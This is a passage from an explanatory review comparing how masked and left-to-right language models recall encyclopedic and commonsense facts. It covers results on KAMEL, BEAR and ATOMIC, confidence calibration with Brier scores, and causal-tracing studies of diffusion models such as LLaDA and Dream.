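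Large models still fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that recall is the bottleneck for factual accuracy in newer models, so weak recall isn't unique to masked training.

### More relations and longer answers

Kalo and Fichtel designed KAMEL for left-to-right models, which can write answers of any length. The prompt contains up to ten solved examples of the same relation, such as "What languages does Barack Obama speak?" with the answer "English;Indonesian". The model then answers a new question in the same format. The score is F1, and alternative names such as "USA" count as correct.

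With ten examples, OPT scored 11.3% at 1.3 billion parameters and 17.6% at 13 billion. Always giving the most frequent answer in the training set would score 9.7%, so the smaller model barely beat a method that ignores the subject.

KAMEL's additional relations explain only a small part of the larger model's drop from the 52.9% it scored on LAMA. On the 40 relations the two tests share, it still scored only 24.0% on KAMEL. Most of the drop must come from KAMEL's facts, which have longer answers and often concern obscure subjects. The model scored zero on "shares border with", where most of the places are municipalities.

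That 52.9% is about 11 points above BERT-large's T-REx score with ten random examples, but the model that achieved it has roughly 40 times as many parameters as BERT-large. The comparison is approximate because the two studies scored answers differently.

BERT-large almost never got dates of birth right, and OPT with 13 billion parameters scored zero on the years of birth in KAMEL, missing by 59 years on average. So masked training can't be the only reason models fail to retain dates.

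KAMEL also includes two relations that resemble commonsense ones. The larger OPT model scored 22.3% on what things are made of and 42.3% on opposites, both above its overall average. The questions concern things with Wikipedia articles, so the scores don't show how well the model would do on everyday things such as butter.

### Can the models' confidence identify right answers?

A model with 20% accuracy could still be useful if its probabilities showed which answers to trust. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested this on BEAR with 21 left-to-right and 8 masked models. They took the top candidate's share of the probability as the model's confidence, which would be 65% for Kampala. A model is well calibrated if about 65% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right.

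All the models were overconfident by this measure. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 45 percentage points for BERT-base and 9 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. More accurate models tend to be better calibrated, so Kissling and colleagues also compared pairs of models with similar accuracy.

For these pairs, they used a more cautious measure, which averages confidence over five wordings of the question and counts a wording as zero if it produces a different answer. If three wordings each gave Kampala with 65% confidence and the other two gave other cities, the confidence in Kampala would be 39%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

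| Masked model | Accuracy | Brier | Left-to-right model | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 335 million | 22.0% | 0.148 | Qwen3.5, 800 million | 21.6% | 0.115 |
| ModernBERT-base, 149 million | 16.8% | 0.152 | Gemma 3, 270 million | 15.5% | 0.116 |
| RoBERTa-large, 355 million | 21.1% | 0.158 | GPT-2 large, 812 million | 21.5% | 0.116 |
| BERT-large, 335 million | 19.3% | 0.196 | OPT, 350 million | 19.0% | 0.127 |
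| RoBERTa-base, 125 million | 16.0% | 0.162 | OPT, 125 million | 15.6% | 0.130 |
| BERT-base, 109 million | 18.1% | 0.205 | GPT-2 medium, 355 million | 18.4% | 0.110 |

The left-to-right model was better calibrated in every pair. Kissling and colleagues think the main reason is that a pseudo-log-likelihood is not a true sentence probability. It can count one association twice, because "Uganda" and "Kampala" each make the other more likely. Doubling the gaps between the four scores for Uganda would raise confidence in Kampala from 65% to 85% without any new evidence. The masked models' poor calibration may therefore come largely from the scoring method.

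ModernBERT, a newer masked model, improved on BERT-large's accuracy by only 2.7 points, but it matched a Qwen3.5 model with more than twice its parameters. Newer left-to-right models don't always recall more than older ones. Gemma 3 scored 53.9% with 12 billion parameters, while the first Gemma scored 62.4% with 7 billion.

### Masked and prefix prompts for commonsense

In *The Maskability Index*, Pouramini and Afsharizadeh (2026) compared two kinds of prompt in T5-base, a model trained mainly to restore hidden text, with some training in left-to-right prediction. A masked prompt leaves a gap for the answer, while a prefix prompt stops where the answer should begin. They tested both on nine relations from ATOMIC 2020, a collection of commonsense knowledge about everyday objects and events.

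After training the model on five examples per relation, the researchers measured the depth of the listed answers, the average token rank that Zhang, Li and colleagues had used on ConceptNet triples. If $D_{\text{prefix}}$ and $D_{\text{mask}}$ are the average depths under the two prompts, the index is

$$\text{MI} = \frac{D_{\text{prefix}} - D_{\text{mask}}}{D_{\text{prefix}}}$$

If the average rank is 1,000 with a prefix prompt and 600 with a masked one, the index is 40%. A negative value means the prefix prompt works better. The last two columns give ROUGE scores, which measure how many words the model's answers share with the listed answers.

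| Relation | Index | ROUGE, masked | ROUGE, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| How others see a person | 48% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| What fills a blank in an event | 43% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| HasProperty | 39% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| AtLocation | 38% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| CapableOf | 36% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| What people use an object for | 35% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| What a person wants afterwards | 19% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| What a person needs beforehand | 4% | 0.34 | 0.38 |
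| Why a person does something | −66% | 0.40 | 0.43 |

T5 did better with masked prompts on all six relations with short answers, including several that ConceptNet also covers. So, at least for T5, filling in a blank does not hurt performance on the kind of commonsense question that BERT often fails.

The results for longer answers are less consistent. Pouramini and Afsharizadeh group the bottom three relations as better suited to prefix prompts, but the masked prompt had the higher ROUGE score for one of them, what a person wants. The researchers acknowledge that common words also distort the index. As a waitress's reason for working, "to earn money" had an average rank of 18, helped by the easily predicted "to", while "exhausted", as a description of her, ranked 1,672nd.

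Both prompts in the experiment went to the same model, so it doesn't compare masked training with left-to-right training. In the ConceptNet tests, which do compare the two, GPT-3 found fewer of the listed answers than BERT-large when each model had one guess, but more when each had a hundred.

### Masked models with billions of parameters

Masked diffusion models can help separate the effect of model size from that of training method. LLaDA, one such model with 8 billion parameters, was trained from scratch to restore hidden tokens. According to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), it is about as accurate on 15 standard tasks as LLaMA-3, a left-to-right model of the same size.

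Dream, with 7 billion parameters, is a less pure example of masked training because it started as the left-to-right model Qwen2.5. *MDPO* (2025) puts Dream's masked training at 580 billion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for Qwen2.5's original training. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) also converts left-to-right models into masked ones, with up to 100 billion parameters. Much of what these converted models recall probably comes from their earlier left-to-right training.

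LLaDA and Dream appear to have no published LAMA, BEAR or ConceptNet scores. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* provides the closest evidence. It tested four models on 1,209 facts before tracing how the models recalled them. Adding up its published counts gives the number of facts for which each model ranked the right answer first with a probability of at least 10%.

| Left-to-right model | Facts recalled | Masked model | Facts recalled |
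|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 835 (69%) | LLaDA | 548 (45%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 676 (56%) | Dream | 621 (51%) |

This apparent advantage for left-to-right models comes from a test that favours them, because it uses only facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The answer also had to be a single token, and LLaMA-3 and LLaDA split words differently. Qwen2.5 and Dream split words the same way, which makes their smaller gap easier to interpret, but Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5's parameters.

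Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, used causal tracing to examine how LLaDA recalls a fact, but hid the subject instead of adding noise to it. Restoring the first nine layers recovered about 94% of the lost probability.

In the first layer, attention adds information about the relation's wording to the subject's representation. When Guo and colleagues let the subject attend only to those words, that layer's attention kept 84% of its effect. The next eight feed-forward layers use the combined information to look up the answer. A left-to-right model can't do this for "Butter is made of", because its representation of "butter" can't include information from the words that follow.

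Dream showed the same pattern, and LLaDA also combined the relation with the object when only the object was visible. Masked training therefore doesn't prevent a large model from using a subject and relation together. But the combined state depends on how the relation is worded, which could help explain why BERT's answers change when a question is paraphrased. The experiments used encyclopedic facts, so they don't show whether LLaDA handles butter and milk this way.

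Cloze tests of diffusion models also need care because the number of masks can strongly hint at the answer, as *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) warns. BEAR's method largely avoids this problem because it scores completed sentences. Researchers could apply it to commonsense triples by comparing "Butter is made of milk" with versions that replace "milk" with "cheese", "wood" and other materials.
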